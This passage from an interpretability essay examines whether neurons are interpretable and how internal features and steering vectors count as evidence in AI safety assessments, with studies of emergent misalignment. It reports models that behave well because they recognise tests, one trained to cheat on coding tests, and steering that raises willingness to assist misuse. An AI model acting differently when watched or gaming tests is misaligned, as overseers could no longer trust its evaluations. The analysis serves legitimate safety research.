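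The list is useful only if people can understand what individual neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the early evidence against neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

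*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs (the experts). Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

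inneratom-ai points out that this ablation left alone one expert that processes every token. Once that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the way a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens before the neurons see them. In two other such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run that check on the model that Goodfire used.

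It is also unclear what counts as one job. Cammarata says that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one considers and on which meanings one treats as the same. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two very different contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but one if judged by what it adds to the output. So even though the neuron itself is fixed, anyone describing it still has to decide whether to count one concept or two.

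Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the use of neurons, but a neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once could still contribute unrelated concepts on different prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) stresses that interpretability is supposed to help with new and unexpected behaviour, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where it is most needed.

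Other critics doubt the larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both objections concern how much of a network people can explain, so neurons could still be the better units for reporting the parts they can explain.

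Neurons seem competitive for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the list of neurons is fixed, researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with its original neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this to find the neurons behind behaviours added in training.

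That comparison works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. In two models trained from scratch, neurons with the same number don't correspond, as with the modular addition networks, so researchers would have to match them much as they match learned features. Even within one model, a fact can be spread over many neurons, so researchers would also need to report frequencies for groups of neurons.

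## Model internals as evidence in safety assessments

Developers already use features and directions of this kind when they judge whether a model is safe to release. A claim based on them may be about location (where in the network something happens), function (what that part computes) or effect (how behaviour changes when researchers alter it). An intervention tests the effect directly but provides only indirect evidence of location and function.

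### The toxic persona feature

A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside the model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in several domains, including health and car maintenance, with three random seeds per dataset.

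They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. Using 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, they identified the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

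The strongest of the ten responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activation also rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any of the aligned ones.

This is good evidence of an effect in GPT-4o, and the effect holds across datasets and seeds. But the search covered one base model, one layer and one autoencoder, and it used the same 44 prompts to pick the features and to measure their effect. Retraining an autoencoder changes many of its features, so this feature might not recur in another autoencoder for GPT-4o, and nobody has reported how often it would.

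The evidence about the feature's function is weaker. Its name comes from reading the texts that activate it most. Steering with the feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature, so several features each seem to affect part of emergent misalignment.

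In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with different autoencoders. Fine-tuning again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. The researchers chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading their descriptions, and 20% of these induced misalignment. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time.

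As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same pool of most-changed features as the selected ones. The random features produced misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. However, the team used a single random seed throughout, and the features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it when subtracted.

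*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used a different method, learning features by comparing models directly, and also found one that controls emergent misalignment, again with a stronger effect when added than when subtracted. The replications are not fully independent, because Vetter and colleagues ranked features on 44 prompts from the same source as Wang and colleagues, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) took its prompts directly from the OpenAI study.

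Emergent misalignment itself is also less stable than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, 11 of them with two seeds. Only two showed it with both seeds, and three gave mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed none, yet Vetter and colleagues got misalignment rates of 23% to 27% from the same model with other data and settings. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely to differences in the length of the training answers.

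In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A feature that explains the overall rate may therefore explain little about a particular kind of harm.

### One misalignment direction or several

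Also in 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction from the average difference in activations between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Models fine-tuned on different datasets gave similar directions, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that emergent misalignment converges on one direction.

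Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They kept the content of some but changed the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code.

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
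| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

Directions agreed when the datasets had a similar conversational format and mostly diverged when one dataset was code. The same change of format cut misalignment rates by about half on average. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore hold only among similar datasets.

Removing directions from a model supports the same conclusion. For an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing a direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. An increase this large is odd for a nearly unrelated direction, and it still needs to be compared with the effect of removing a random one. Still, using the code direction as a general remedy would have made this model worse.

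Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads instead of directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far copying a head's output into the original model moved its activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, and any two of the top-five lists have a Jaccard index of 3/7 (0.43). Three random lists of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

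They then replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model and measured the share of misaligned answers:

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads beat all ten random sets in every version, but with ten sets the smallest possible p-value for one version is 1/11, or about 0.09. The published confidence intervals all exclude zero, but they come from resampling nine prompts, so they don't cover variation between training runs, and each dataset had only one run. All three datasets also belong to the family in which Li and colleagues found similar directions, so an obvious next test is to fine-tune on insecure code and see whether the same heads are selected.

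These results support claims about location and effect. They also provide some evidence about function, because copying the three shared heads' outputs from one version to another restored between 59% and 119% of their effect on the model's preference between fixed answers. Haseeb and Tahir rightly do not claim that the heads compute the same thing.

For directions, even location is hard to infer from an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation

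o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where v is the steering vector, α its strength, o₀ and o the output scores before and after steering, and J the matrix that converts small changes in activations into changes in output. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ give the same output, and no test of behaviour can tell them apart. In one experiment on the sentiment of a model's answers, vectors from two extraction methods pointed in nearly opposite directions (a similarity of −0.54) but had about the same effect.

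The proof is less general than it sounds, because J changes from prompt to prompt and a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Two vectors can also appear equivalent because neither has much effect. The result is still a good reason not to treat a successful steering vector as the model's own representation of a concept.

### Steering a model's awareness of tests

A model may behave well in a safety test partly because it recognises the test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) describes an attempt to measure this. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios that gave it the chance, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it might be in a test.

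Researchers then subtracted directions related to this awareness. Some came from an autoencoder and others from pairs of sentences, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. Subtracting each direction made the model mention tests less often. Most left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Ten random features of equal length produced no misbehaviour.

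The highest rate should be treated with caution because it is the largest of several noisy results. If the researchers had tried ten awareness directions and ten random ones, the largest effect would fall in the awareness group half the time even if the labels meant nothing. The fact that several awareness directions had an effect and none of the random ones did is better evidence. The highest rate is also imprecise, since eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%.

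Anthropic also varied the scenarios and the version of the model. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent. On prompts about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero, though the model had mentioned tests in only 10% of those. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering. The effect depends on the scenario, so it would be wrong to quote 8% as the model's hidden rate of misalignment.

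The experiment also does not settle what the directions represent. Anthropic acknowledged that a direction might mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, or that steering might just impair the model's reasoning. Researchers checked whether the features matter without steering by testing whether the features' activations predicted which of 1,000 answers from the earlier version were misaligned. The activations predicted this better than chance, but only weakly.

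In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four awareness vectors and better-matched controls. The control vectors also came from sentence pairs, but with irrelevant content, such as a train arriving or leaving. Only one awareness vector had a clear effect in simulated conversations, mainly making the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic gave two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than tests suggest, or suspecting a test may simply be part of how it recognises misuse.

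In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero with every steering vector. But on the blackmail test, a tool that describes activations in words still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness after steering.

Good behaviour under steering is harder to interpret if steering doesn't reliably remove the model's awareness of being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of runs. If steering removed its awareness every time, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in 50 runs would be 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If steering worked in only 30% of runs, the probability would be 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, so 50 runs without misbehaviour would do little to rule out the hypothesis.

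Outside researchers have reported related problems with steering experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes steering four open models at many layers on 1,000 prompts, but the scores were close to zero before any steering, so they had little room to fall. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that a control vector made by randomly flipping signs can still overlap with the direction under test.

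A developer's safety assessment is about the one model it plans to release, so variation between training runs matters less here than in research on emergent misalignment. It is more useful to report how results vary across vectors, scenarios and controls. For Opus 4.6, a short summary would be that one of four vectors had a clear effect in simulated conversations and none did in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

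### Internals in overall risk judgements

Behaviour and capability seem to carry more weight than internals in developers' overall conclusions. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment to low, attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

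The evaluation group METR reviews these reports. To review the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) used the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the model's capabilities and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic. Experiments on internals were therefore one part of a much larger body of evidence.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's newer assessment and tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited capability does not depend on claims about model internals, but it will weaken as models improve. Assessments will then depend more on evidence about what models are disposed to do.

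### A detector for two rival mechanisms

Reporting a distribution can change a decision even when it doesn't change the most likely explanation. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some harmful behaviour. If it does, the cause could be mechanism A, mechanism B, both, or something the auditor hasn't listed. Suppose the weights are 0.44 for A only, 0.40 for B only, 0.13 for both and 0.02 for neither, as in the example of two schooling measures.

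A detector that reads A covers 0.58 of the weight, and one that reads both A and B covers 0.98. If a detector always responds when a mechanism it reads is present and never otherwise, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model has the harmful behaviour when the detector does not respond. The last column uses the weights from the version of the example in which A and B each had a prior probability of 0.1.

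| Result | Equal prior | Prior of 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10% | 10% |
| A is silent | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| A and B are both silent | 0.25% | 2.1% |

The absence of a warning sign under A only about halves the risk, but an auditor who had read only that A was the best explanation might conclude that the model was safe.

Adding a detector for B also produces more false alarms. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is harmful and that each detector gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless episodes. Per 1,000 episodes, the second detector catches another 0.4 harmful ones on average and adds about ten false alarms. Adding it is worthwhile if missing a harmful episode is at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm, or 26 times with the other prior. The choice of prior therefore hardly affects the decision to add B, but it changes how reassuring two silent detectors are by a factor of about eight.

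The figure of 0.58 is also optimistic because, if both mechanisms are present and either can cause the behaviour, A may be inactive when B causes harm. If the detector has to catch each episode as it happens, an assessor can then rely on only the 0.44 for A alone. The weights don't show whether A and B are redundant in this way.

### What "no harmful mechanism was found" covers

When neither detector fires, the remaining risk is 0.25% under one prior and 2.1% under the other, because the priors put different weight on mechanisms outside the list. A report that researchers found no harmful mechanism is therefore hard to use unless it states which alternatives they searched for and how likely the search was to find them.

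For Opus 4.6, Anthropic inspected the features whose activations changed most between several stages of post-training and found no especially concerning patterns. A similar comparison for Sonnet 4.5 had revealed a sharp rise in awareness of being tested, so the method can detect some relevant changes. But it can't detect a mechanism that was present at the first stage and didn't change, or one that the autoencoder has no feature for. It may also miss important features that changed less, because Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had changed and how well it steered the model.

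A search for one mechanism can miss another. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the resulting models gave misaligned and often incoherent answers, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. They think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. A monitor that tracked only this feature would have missed the effect.

Testing the search on models with a planted problem would measure its sensitivity. Suppose it finds the problem in 18 of 20 such models. If every plausible mechanism resembled the planted ones, a negative result would multiply the odds of a harmful mechanism by about 0.1. If the method could not detect 30% of the plausible mechanisms, the factor would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The 30% is a judgement, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

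Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was favourable because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, an automated judge could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Without using the test prompts, they still found the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features among the 100 that rose most on the fine-tuning data. But confirming that these features caused misbehaviour required knowing which misbehaviour to measure.

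### Objections to reporting distributions

An average over explanations is harder to understand than a single circuit, because "A with probability 0.58 and B with probability 0.53" doesn't describe any mechanism. Researchers can make the result easier to understand by describing each complete explanation and giving its weight. In the detector example, either A or B alone probably causes the behaviour (0.84), and both together are unlikely (0.13).

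The numbers may also look more precise than they are. Weights such as 0.58 come from a model list and a prior, and for emergent misalignment nobody has worked out the likelihoods needed to calculate a posterior. Even the measurements of behaviour are rough. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.60 between human ratings and their automated judge's scores. Where a probability can be calculated, it helps to give a range across priors, such as 0.81 to 0.98 for the detector that reads both mechanisms. Otherwise, plain counts are less misleading than probabilities, because a statement such as "Three of the top five heads recurred in three fine-tuned models with the same base" shows how small the sample is.

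Repetition costs compute, and the costs are very uneven. The autoencoder for GPT-4o took 136 billion tokens to train, while each harmful dataset had about 6,000 examples. It is tempting to repeat only the cheap step. Suppose that a feature's measured effect varies between dictionaries with a variance of 4 and between fine-tuning seeds with a variance of 1. With D dictionaries and S seeds for each, the variance of the average is

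4/D + 1/(DS)

One dictionary with three seeds gives 4.3, and increasing the number of seeds to 30 only lowers this to 4.0. Two dictionaries with three seeds each give 2.2. If a second dictionary is impractical, the researcher can at least report that the variation between dictionaries is unknown. More prompts and random controls are usually easy to add. Repetition is most useful where a different result would change the decision.

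The most serious challenge comes from researchers with a pragmatic view of interpretability, who judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as detecting a misaligned model, rather than by whether it finds the true mechanism. On this view, it doesn't matter much that many steering vectors are equivalent. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was useful because it showed that some good behaviour in tests depended on directions related to test awareness, even though nobody knows exactly what those directions represent.

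Results from OpenAI also support this position. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the toxic persona feature's activation rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once the share of incorrect data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. Such an early warning is useful whatever the feature represents.

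This seems the right standard for many purposes, but it still requires a distribution, over a detector's performance instead of over explanations. A detector's success on the models used to develop it is a single estimate, and a developer needs to know how often it works on new models, datasets and kinds of misbehaviour. For example, removing the misalignment direction derived from insecure code worsened the behaviour of a model trained on medical advice. Developers can also measure task performance only for failures that someone has thought to test. For other failures, they have to rely on an account of which mechanisms are plausible and which of those their tools would miss.
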